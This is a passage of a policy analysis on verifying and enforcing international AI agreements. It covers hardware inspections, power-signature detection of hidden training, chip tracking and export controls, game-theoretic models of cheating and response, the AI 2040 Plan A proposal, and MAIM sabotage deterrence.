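Those inspectors would work close to some of the industry's most valuable secrets. A thief needs only a model's weights, the numbers set during training, to run a copy. The draft treaty lets inspectors see training code and data only under supervision and forbids them to take storage devices away. But an expert could still remember a useful technique.

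Inspections of frontier AI face the same trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman found in earlier arms control. The trade-off may be less severe for AI than it was for missiles, because a program can examine secret information and report only a yes or a no. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters of computers that both sides help guard. Inspectors would supply and protect the computers so that they could trust the results, while the operator would control everything that left the building to keep its model from leaking.

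By 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute had used Confidential Computing in a trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that works on privacy technology. The trial suggests the idea can work when everyone cooperates, but it did not test whether the hardware would withstand a government trying to defeat it.

The operator also has to trust the inspectors' equipment. A monitoring device could contain a hidden transmitter or a way to sabotage the data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple public design, watch the devices being made and take apart a random sample. They also suggest keeping the devices off the internet.

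Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, offer a way to avoid having to trust the same processor. They designed a gateway for all the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It would work like this:

1. The gateway cleans up each message by replacing technical details that could carry a hidden signal.
2. It computes a hash of the contents, the same kind of fingerprint that Altmann proposes for recordings of drone attacks.
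3. The inspectors receive the fingerprints, and the operator keeps the original data.
4. Later, the inspectors choose some fingerprints at random. The operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which checks the data without showing it to the inspectors.

An optical splitter, a passive component that divides a beam of light, gives the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the operator can confirm that the inspectors are getting only fingerprints. Each side relies on its own processors to check the other's.

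As with the drone recordings, inspectors could rely on random checks. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 checks would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however much data passed through the gateway.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device, which so far exists only as a design, is meant to stop an operator from secretly sending the results of a forbidden training run out of the building through the cables. Even if it works, it can't directly prevent the run itself, and someone would still have to make sure that nobody carried the results out or added another connection.

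### What tests in 2026 have shown

The best evidence that sensors can recognise hidden training comes from *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026). Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. A program learned the patterns in the current when the chip was answering queries or sitting idle, the two permitted states, and flagged anything that looked different.

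The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training, even though Kimpson had disguised some of it in five ways. When it ran continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

Inspectors using this method would not have to predict how an operator might cheat, but they would need complete and accurate recordings of the permitted work. Kimpson found that incomplete recordings could produce almost constant false alarms, which would at least reveal a problem. If an operator corrupted the recordings, the program could miss forbidden training without any sign that it was failing.

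Two other teams in 2026 trained software on examples of both permitted and forbidden work. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp used measurements of electric current to distinguish training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari achieved 98 per cent across nine types of chip, using measurements from the chips themselves. Both systems did worse against some disguises that were not in their training examples, and in one case detection fell to 43 per cent. Gargiulo and Kulp added a second test that restored their detection rate to at least 98 per cent.

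Kimpson's experiment used one chip and a model with only 168 million parameters. It did not test an operator who studied the detector and adjusted to it, as a government probably would. False alarms could also become a serious problem with many chips. If each of 10,000 chips raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 an hour. They could ignore isolated alarms and look for many at once, since a large training run uses thousands of chips together. But an experiment on a single chip can't show how well this would work.

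### Chips that inspectors don't know about

All of these devices are useless on chips that inspectors haven't found. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China in general, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

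Knowing who owns the chips doesn't necessarily reveal where they are. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 15 per cent of them, though it looked only for large sites and only in public sources. Governments could find many more with tax records, building permits and spies.

Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100 chips. But a site with 1,000 H100s, too small for satellites to spot reliably, could reach the proposed treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 23 days if the chips ran at half their theoretical speed.

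Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, partly because developers can link several sites to train one model. Monitors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Finding existing chips would then be a large task at the start of the agreement, but not a permanent one. Police could examine sales records and question the technicians who install data centres.

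This works only if governments want to find the chips in their own countries. A government hiding a data centre would control the police who were supposed to look for it. Its rivals would have to rely on their own intelligence and on whistleblowers, and a smaller site would give them fewer people to question. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for AI agreements and found that the proposals focused more on monitoring known data centres than on finding hidden ones. They expect that as violations require less compute, the search for hidden chips will be the first part of an agreement to fail.

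### When better algorithms need fewer chips

Engineers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by two-thirds every year. If a dangerous system took 10,000 H100 chips to train today, this trend would cut the number to about 1,100 in two years and to 14 in six. Their treaty would not require anyone to declare a cluster that small.

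Progress could also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about seven, roughly as much as two years of ordinary progress would. A similar discovery could make an agreed limit on compute too high before governments had time to lower it.

Scher and colleagues want to restrict research because AI could keep improving through better algorithms if governments limited only the number of chips. If the research limits worked, the training limits would remain useful for much longer. But researchers can develop some ideas with little equipment, and an algorithm fits on a memory stick. Inspectors might find forbidden techniques in the medium-sized training runs they approve, but a secret project would not submit its code to them.

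The research ban would therefore depend mostly on whistleblowers, interviews and spies, the checks whose reliability is hardest to judge. It would also require governments to watch scientists. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how states might check compliance with such a ban, but warns that people could misuse the methods and that publishing them could help cheaters.

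Baker and colleagues doubt that governments can permanently stop an AI capability from spreading, since chips are becoming faster and more plentiful. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences against what those systems can do. Governments could gain more time by limiting chip production or the most expensive experiments, though Baker and colleagues acknowledge this would be costly.

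A delay also makes a training limit less useful if developers build dangerous systems before the limit takes effect. Scher and colleagues admit that governments would then have to control how people use finished models. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so inspectors would have to find much smaller groups of chips.

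## Would cheating be answered in time?

Finding a hidden data centre doesn't stop the work inside it. In a January 1961 Foreign Affairs article, "After Detection—What?", the strategist Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, complained that the arms control debate focused mostly on how to catch violators and too little on what would happen to them afterwards. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, quotes his warning that detection won't deter a state that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

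Four things have to happen before a violator pays for cheating, and each takes time:

1. Someone has to notice the violation.
2. The injured government has to believe the evidence. It usually has to persuade its allies and its own public too, and Iklé thought they would need evidence that looked authoritative and impartial.
3. It has to work out who was responsible. Roberts points out that forbidden work may take place in private facilities. If a company secretly trains a powerful model, its government may have ordered the work, ignored it or known nothing about it.
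4. It has to choose a response and carry it out before the violator's gain becomes decisive.

Iklé was pessimistic about the last step because an injured government might value other policies more than punishing a violation that had already succeeded. NIPP (2026), a publication from an American institute critical of arms control, claims that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that the United States keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped.

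Other countries may care even less. Roberts observed in 2001 that Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had shown little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states had shown little interest in Iraq's. An agreement between the United States and China would partly avoid this problem, since each would feel directly threatened if the other cheated. But either might still need help from countries that felt safe.

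### A plan that expects cheating

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. It describes an agreement between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. The group recommends the plan but doesn't predict that governments will adopt it.

The plan assumes that neither government trusts the other. *Introducing Plan A* explains that the two would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips, and put them in data centres that both sides can audit. In *Executive summary*, the blogger hardlyworking1 writes that under the plan, countries would declare their compute and pause all new training runs while they negotiated. Training would then resume, but companies would have to publish their research. In 2035, when AI matched the best human experts, the countries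 would pause again for five years.

Kokotajlo defends the plan in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. His group estimates that large data centres, which governments could declare, hold about 99 per cent of the compute useful for AI, leaving little for a secret project. Kokotajlo argues that if a project that small could build superintelligence in two years, one using the declared data centres could do it in a few months.

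This is a good argument against a cheat that hopes to reach superintelligence first. However, it holds only if the other side notices in time and resumes development, because its data centres make no progress towards superintelligence during a pause. Kokotajlo also accepts that a secret project could achieve a great deal over decades.

Another problem with the plan is that companies would keep building data centres to serve customers, so the race would resume with far more compute if the agreement collapsed. This problem grows worse the longer the agreement lasts. Kokotajlo imagines that the two countries are a year away from superintelligence when they make the deal in 2029. If the deal broke down in 2033, they might be only a month away.

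His group therefore wants each country to be able to destroy the other's new data centres, an arrangement it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Chips could require a regular code from the rival country and stop working if the code didn't arrive. Or the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada. If the agreement collapsed, each country could seize its rival's data centres without attacking the rival's home territory. Kokotajlo expects that the owners would destroy their chips first to keep them out of enemy hands, which would serve the same purpose.

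Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitors can show whether a state has broken a promise but can't give it a reason to keep accepting the deal as leaders, technology and relative power change. He also thinks the concessions that attract China to the plan, such as access to American algorithms and time for Chinese companies to catch up, would make it unacceptable in Washington, while a deal that preserved America's lead would be unacceptable to China.

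Kokotajlo thinks China might accept a deal because it fears losing control of AI or because it realises it is losing the race. But his group gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20 per cent chance, and Friedman reports that its own analysis puts the chance of collapse or serious damage within ten years at about 48 per cent.

Even if a crisis persuaded both governments to sign, they would need political will again to act on a reported violation. A president alarmed enough to sign in 2029 would have to leave office by January 2037, during the second pause. A successor might have to decide whether some missing chips justified ending an agreement that had brought roughly eight years of safety and economic growth.

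### Why waiting shortens the response window

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) uses a mathematical model to study how much time a country would have to respond to cheating. In the main example, two countries agree to pause research for three years. The leader is six months ahead of the follower, which may secretly resume its research during the pause.

The follower can advance by doing its own research and by copying the leader. At first, copying provides 81 per cent of its progress, but it has less left to copy as it catches up. It therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, even though it started only six months behind.

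Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months but that, because of diminishing returns, research capacity doubles only every year. If the follower waits a year before cheating, it starts from the same level of AI but can do research faster, and it catches up in 8.61 months. If it waits two years, it needs only 5.74 months. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to respond, although its lead looks the same as it did when the pause began.

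Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter the follower. Each country's payoffs are ordered as in the prisoner's dilemma:

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It cheats and its rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both keep the agreement | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while its rival advances | 0.6 |

If the leader catches the follower in time, the leader resumes development and both countries race. The follower then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Keeping the agreement would give it 2.5, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 per cent (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5).

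The chance of catching a cheat depends on the amount of monitoring and the length of the window. If monitors discover a secret project at an average rate of m per month, their chance of discovering it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). If the window halves, m has to double to keep the chance the same.

Monitoring costs each country 27m. Keeping the agreement is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring.

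| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 when the window falls to 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. After that, monitors could still deter cheating, but the countries would rather race than pay for them.

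If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last through month 31.8. By then, the rest of the three-year pause would be too short for the follower to catch up, so the model would no longer apply. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would not cooperate at all, because they would need a window of 13.79 months and would start with only 12.

How quickly the leader responds also matters a great deal. If it needs one month to restart after discovering the violation, cooperation fails after month 14.8 instead of 18.9. If it needs two months, cooperation fails after month 10.9. A few weeks of argument over the evidence could therefore end cooperation several months earlier.

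These figures illustrate how the model works. They are not estimates of how long a real agreement would last.

### What the dates depend on

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and says some of the values behind them aren't based on evidence. The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time come from an example by the AI Futures Project, so the model isn't an independent test of that group's plan.

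Faster growth in compute would make the agreement fail sooner. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would end after month 10.9. An agreement would be even harder if the two countries had equal compute. The follower, still six months behind, could then catch up in 4.4 months by doing its own research. The two countries could not start an agreement at the original cost of monitoring, but they could if monitoring cost half as much.

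The model also assumes that being overtaken is a disaster for the leader, even if the follower hasn't finished building the more advanced AI that both want. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the three-year pause, the follower takes the lead long before the pause ends. But the leader does research much faster and still finishes first, in month 39.6. This supports Kokotajlo's claim that a small secret project would struggle to win the whole race. The follower would gain a decisive advantage only if it could use its temporary lead, perhaps to attack or coerce the leader.

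Gan counts the resources that countries spend on monitoring but leaves out the secrets that inspections might reveal to an enemy, a risk that Coe and Vaynman consider very important. If governments valued those secrets as highly as the resources, the total cost of monitoring would double, and they would never cooperate in the main example.

Cooperation could last longer, until month 25.5, if the agreement also required the follower to match the leader's safety research, because cooperating would then be worth more to both sides. Gan adds that countries might have more reason to keep an agreement if they expected to renew it repeatedly, as in other repeated games.

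Publishing research under Plan A would make it easier to see what the declared projects were doing, but would also give a secret project more to copy. In Gan's model, halving the rate of copying increases the follower's catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, so a rule that made copying easier would presumably shorten it. Disabling new data centres would offset some of the growth in compute, but would not affect chips that a cheat had hidden.

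Even when the monitoring in the model works as intended, it deters cheating but does little to protect against it. With just enough monitoring to deter the follower, a follower that cheated anyway would have a 68 per cent chance of success. Reducing that chance to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring and cost more than three times what the countries would be willing to pay. Knowing that a rational rival wouldn't cheat would do little to reassure a government that feared its rival was reckless.

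### Possible responses

Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, distinguished between world opinion, political reactions, military measures that restore the situation without the agreement, and measures that go further. For a violation of an AI agreement, the main choices would probably be these:

| Response | Speed | Cost to the state that responds | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
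| Resume AI development | Fast if laboratories and chips are ready | It revives the race and its dangers | Depends on whether racing is better than falling behind |
| Impose sanctions | Quick to announce but slow to work | Lost trade and disputes with allies | Higher if the violator needs the trade |
| Disable compute | Very fast if kill switches work | The rival will probably do the same | Uncertain, because nobody has tried it |
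| Use force | Fast once the target is known | Possible war | Low for minor violations by a nuclear power |

A state that responds to cheating by resuming development only regains what it gave up. Iklé thought this was a weak deterrent because a cheat would gain an advantage if it wasn't caught and be no worse off if it was.

The same response is more effective in Gan's model because Gan assumes that both countries prefer the agreement to a race. The follower loses 1.5 points if its cheating ends the agreement. But a government that signed reluctantly, and would be almost as happy racing, has little to lose. Iklé wanted the injured state to threaten more than restoration, such as a military build-up that would leave the violator permanently worse off. He recognised that the state making the threat would have to accept higher spending and a more dangerous rivalry.

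A threat to resume racing may also be hard to believe. Gan replaces the risks in the main example with those from the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which an immediate race has an 80 per cent chance of causing catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would rather let the follower advance than join the race, so the follower has no reason to fear being caught. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research has made racing less dangerous, and cooperation lasts only from then until month 10.4. The fear of AI that gives governments a reason to agree to a pause can also make them unwilling to end it when a rival cheats.

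Sanctions don't require anyone to resume dangerous research. Iklé expected them to work better on cautious governments than on adventurous ones and thought they would be hard to sustain. According to Roberts, the American negotiator Robert Gallucci said sanctions played an important role in bringing North Korea to a nuclear agreement in the 1990s. North Korea later built nuclear weapons anyway. Cutting off chips might slow a secret AI project that needed new ones, but a project that already had enough could finish before the shortage mattered.

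Kill switches could work much faster, though only on chips that contain them. The government that used them would probably lose its own new data centres, so it would hesitate to use them over anything less than a serious violation. Kokotajlo wants this loss to be large so that governments don't destroy data centres over trivial disputes.

Friedman worries that vulnerable data centres would make a crisis more dangerous. Submarines that can survive a nuclear attack give a government time to think, because it can still retaliate later. A government whose data centres could be shut down by a rival at any moment would have a reason to act first, perhaps by seizing the rival's chips or racing ahead. Governments could reduce this danger by requiring several officials to approve the use of a kill switch, or by requiring a waiting period before it was used, but a waiting period would also give a cheat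 more time.

Force would be the most dangerous choice. Kokotajlo points out that if China had to fire missiles at data centres near Washington, a world war could easily follow. Building data centres abroad is meant to reduce that risk, but he admits it wouldn't eliminate it. An attack would also be useless if the attacker didn't know where the secret project was, or if someone had already copied the finished model elsewhere.

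On a battlefield, an army could respond to a rival's forbidden autonomous drones by switching on autonomous software in its own drones, if it had prepared the software in advance. But the rival might see these preparations as evidence of cheating. Under Altmann's scheme for recording attacks, inspectors would see the recordings only months later, so an army that waited for the inspectors to see them might lose many battles before it responded.

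### False alarms

A state can appear to be cheating when it isn't. Kokotajlo gives the example of smuggled chips. If the Chinese government doesn't know where they all are, it can't account for them, and the United States may suspect it of hiding them in a secret project. He recommends that the United States either enforce its chip export restrictions properly or repeal them, so that the Chinese government at least knows where China's chips are.

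The evidence for a real violation may be just as unclear. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons, known as "Yellow Rain", in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. It failed to convince many friendly governments, and Roberts says the episode damaged their trust in American evidence. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that it linked to weapons work, but it could not persuade critics that the factory had made weapons. Roberts adds that some governments may have found it easier to question American evidence than to impose penalties.

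Suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance of cheating in any year. Suppose also that monitors would detect the cheating 80 per cent of the time, but would raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years when the rival was honest. In 1,000 such years, they would raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. After an alarm, there would therefore be only about a 30 per cent chance that the rival had cheated.

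Gan's model leaves out false alarms, but its payoffs can be used to estimate how sure of cheating a government would need to be before it responded. Assuming that both sides race once the government resumes development, resuming gives it 1.0. Waiting gives it 2.5 if the rival is honest but only 0.6 if the rival is cheating. Resuming is the better choice only if the chance of cheating is above 79 per cent.

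A second, independent check with the same accuracy would confirm 32 of the 40 correct alarms but also about 9 or 10 of the 95 false ones. That would raise the chance that a confirmed alarm was correct to 77 per cent, which still isn't quite enough. A third would raise it to 96 per cent. If each extra check took a month, however, the government would respond two months later, the delay that in Gan's example ends cooperation at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

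This also offers another explanation for the American hesitation that NIPP criticises. Officials may sometimes ignore violations to protect an agreement, but they may also hesitate because the evidence is too weak to justify destroying one that benefits both sides. A cheat can exploit either kind of hesitation by offering innocent explanations, giving inspectors access a little at a time, or breaking the rules in ways honest states often do by accident.

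Gan suggests that a long agreement could require faster detection as time goes on, or schedule an earlier end to the pause. Faster detection would give governments more time to respond, but monitors might have to report weaker evidence, which would cause more false alarms. An earlier end to the pause would avoid that problem by leaving a cheat less time to catch up, but researchers would also have less time to make AI safe.

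## Can those who refuse to agree be restrained anyway?

Inspections and penalties for cheating only work on rivals that have signed an agreement. Some states won't sign one, and nobody would ask armed groups or criminals to. Governments that want limits on AI can write a treaty without the holdouts, deny them chips, threaten to sabotage their projects or try to stay ahead of them.

### A treaty among willing states

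Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) urged governments to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the Geneva talks, four years before Russia blocked formal negotiations there. It proposed a process in which no state would have a veto, like the one that produced the cluster munitions ban. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control, and regulate the rest.

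Such talks can be quick. The treaties banning landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons each took seven to 15 months from launch to adoption. Negotiators never held a vote on the first two, but Human Rights Watch thinks the possibility of a vote made them more willing to compromise. In the talks on the 2017 nuclear weapons treaty, the Netherlands challenged the final text and the other states outvoted it.

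Support for a treaty on autonomous weapons shrinks as the commitment becomes more definite. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries in favour of binding rules. The group's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports that 98 backed them midway through the November conference. As of August, only 66 members of the Geneva convention had said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' text, one more than the 65 needed to demand a negotiating conference.

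That group is growing. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) traces it to a joint statement by 42 countries in September 2025, and Human Rights Watch later counted 70 members. But a government can call a text a good basis for negotiation without being willing to defy Russia and the United States. The willing states would also have to insist on deciding by vote, or Russia could come to the new conference and block agreement there too.

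Wan and colleagues concede that a treaty of this kind wouldn't bind the largest military powers at first, but they expect its standard to spread. They think the cluster munitions ban's standard spread because the ban made using the weapons more damaging to a state's reputation. That ban had the advantage that two-thirds of the states that made or used cluster munitions took part in the talks. The nuclear-armed states, whose restraint mattered most, all stayed out of the talks on the nuclear ban, though Human Rights Watch points out that their absence removed opposition to ambitious terms.

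A treaty on autonomous weapons might fall somewhere between the two. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, relaying a Guardian report, says that Ukraine, China and Iran expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one. If Ukraine and China joined, the treaty would cover two major drone producers. However, China may be open to a protocol only if it also binds the United States.

States close to a hostile holdout would have the most to lose from joining a ban. Finland left the landmine treaty for this reason, and it would have a similar reason to avoid a ban on autonomous drones if Russia had them. Members could promise restraint only towards each other, much as Britain and France did under the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Finland might then join, but it would want to build and store the drones in case Russia attacked. The treaty therefore couldn't ban production, and it is hard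 to stigmatise a weapon that members stockpile themselves.

### Denying the chips

A government needs chips to train a frontier AI system, and the United States can make them hard to get without a signed agreement. It began restricting sales to China in October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the controls aimed to limit China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture chips "critical for military advantage".

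A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the controls covered chip shipments to China and to Chinese companies, but not computing power that those companies rented from data centres elsewhere, including in Southeast Asia. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company based in China or another restricted country more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the threshold at about 750 H100 chips.

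The rule makes suppliers find out who the real customer is. A subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers a customer that trains models on a Chinese company's behalf, and the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use if a data centre won't provide information about its customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that owners of chips already installed abroad need permission to start renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold.

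To reduce smuggling, the United States also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies there are exempt if they send monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates now need licences too, except for deals that involve only approved organisations.

The threshold still leaves Chinese companies room for medium-sized projects, though it makes the largest ones difficult. At half their theoretical speed, 750 H100s could do 10²⁴ operations in about a month, enough to break the limit in Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty. They could match the training of DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model from late 2024, in about three months, but a run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than eight years. A company might also rent just under the threshold from several unconnected data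 centres, which would be a poor way to train one large model but a good way to run experiments or serve customers. A company that needs more can apply to BIS, which will consider applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. In 2025 CNAS estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand there in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If the chips were all H100s in one data centre, 10,000 would take about eight months to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, while 140,000 would take 17 days. Smuggled chips probably end up with many buyers, so any one project would take longer. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) links the new rule to reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling.

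There is some evidence that the controls have hurt Chinese AI companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. But nobody can observe how far behind they would have been without the controls, and American companies also started with a lead and had more money. The shortage may even have helped Chinese engineers by forcing them to get more out of each chip. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 chips that Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy the original American rules.

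Even a strict chip embargo would have little effect on autonomous drones. A drone can recognise a truck using a small processor instead of an H100, and China makes plenty of these processors. Chip controls can slow a holdout's frontier AI, but they become weaker as Chinese factories improve or better algorithms reduce the number of chips a project needs.

### Threatening sabotage

A state could also deter a holdout by threatening to wreck its project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to build an AI powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. Each state would expect this and so would not try.

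The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war without being destroyed itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that states already have the means and motive to disrupt AI projects, and that governments should make the resulting stand-off stable. They contrast this approach with calls for one country to seize a monopoly on superintelligence, and deny that they are urging anyone to attack data centres.

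For the threat to work, rivals must be able to see a dangerous project, and the project must be vulnerable to attack. Weakness in either can make the threat fail. Suppose a state values dominance at 10, the existing situation at 5 and a sabotaged project at 3. It will hold back only if the chance of being stopped is above 71 per cent. A rival with an 80 per cent chance of noticing the project, and an 80 per cent chance of wrecking it once noticed, will stop it only 64 per cent of the time. If both chances rise to 90 per cent, the rival will stop it 81 per cent of the time, and the threat works. But if there is also a one-in-ten chance that the rival will back down, that figure falls to 73 per cent, which is barely enough.

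The case for MAIM is strongest while frontier projects depend on huge data centres, which are hard to hide. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, so they don't count it as racing. But they worry that if engineers learn to keep out hackers and saboteurs, the only threat left will be a missile strike, and they consider deterrence that relies on one dangerously unstable.

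Companies have good reasons to build those protections. The defences that stop a criminal from stealing a model's weights also make it harder for a foreign government to corrupt the training run. A state that wanted to preserve MAIM would have to leave its data centres exposed to its rival while securing them against everyone else. The kill switches in the AI Futures Project's plan are one way to do this, but both sides would have to agree to install them, and a holdout would refuse.

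Earlier attacks on nuclear programmes also suggest that an attack can fail to stop a project and can make the next one harder to detect. Stuxnet, a computer worm usually attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein continued his nuclear programme in secret and put more resources into it. China or the United States could respond to an attack with nuclear weapons, which Iran and Iraq could not, so a country would have to be much more frightened to risk attacking either one.

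States would also need a clear threshold, because almost every step towards superintelligence also has ordinary commercial uses. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in the magazine AI Frontiers in 2025 that governments might miss a breakthrough that needed little computing power, or mistake harmless work for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in the same magazine that deterrence can work without perfect information. Nuclear deterrence does, and leaders often leave their exact limits vague. But it is usually meant to prevent an attack, which everyone would notice, while MAIM is meant to prevent a stage of research. If the threshold is too early, rivals may attack a project that would never have threatened them, and if it is too late, they may have only weeks to act.

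The threat is also believable only if a lead in AI would be decisive. If Fearon is right that the loser of an AI race could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, few governments would risk a war to stop a rival from winning.

### Staying ahead

Some people would rather win the competition than restrain the rival. US Vice-President JD Vance told the New York Times in May 2025 that if the United States paused and China didn't, Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. On this view, limits at home are harmful because they give the lead to the state that least deserves it.

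A lead could make AI safer as well as stronger, because a government comfortably ahead can stop to test a system, while one level with its rival may feel it can't. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues' model, doubling the leader's advantage from 0.3 to 0.6 would cut the chance of disaster from 70 to 40 per cent.

But this works only if the leader uses its lead to work on safety. In the model, the leader always does, because it gains nothing from winning by a wider margin. A real government may want a wider margin for its own sake, and companies in the same country can be in a close race with each other even when that country is far ahead. If three American companies are within weeks of one another, a seven-month lead over China doesn't give any of them seven months to spare.

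How much a country loses by restraining itself also depends on the kind of restraint. A country that pauses training gives up progress for as long as the pause lasts. If a law requires a month of safety tests before release, researchers can work on the next model during that month, so the country doesn't necessarily fall a month further behind. Legal reviews can delay a new weapon, but they may also keep an army from buying one that attacks its own troops. The argument against unilateral restraint is much stronger against a pause than against testing rules or legal reviews, although people often use it against all three.

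Being first does not protect a country from losing control of its own system either, as Katzke and Futerman point out. A country can also lose its lead through theft. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and the Soviet Union shortened that period by stealing the design. A thief who copies a finished AI model gets the model itself, not just instructions for building it.

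The United States tried to use its nuclear monopoly to obtain an agreement. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, it offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled atomic energy everywhere. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and suspected that the plan would preserve the American advantage. It refused, and tested its own bomb in 1949. The failure shows why a follower may distrust a leader's offer. If the follower stops first, it gives up its chance of catching up, while the leader keeps everything it has learned. But one failure doesn't prove that a leader can never make a successful offer.

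### Armed groups and criminals

Armed groups don't negotiate arms treaties, and they can be dangerous without winning an AI race. The UN human rights office warned before the November conference that autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminal organisations, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can already easily buy some autonomous weapons, or build them.

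Governments can still restrain non-state groups through the people who supply them. In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to ban such groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to control the related materials. Russia, China and the United States could all support a similar rule for autonomous weapons, because none of them wants criminals to have drone swarms and, unlike a ban that covered armies, the rule would not require them to give up any weapons of their own.

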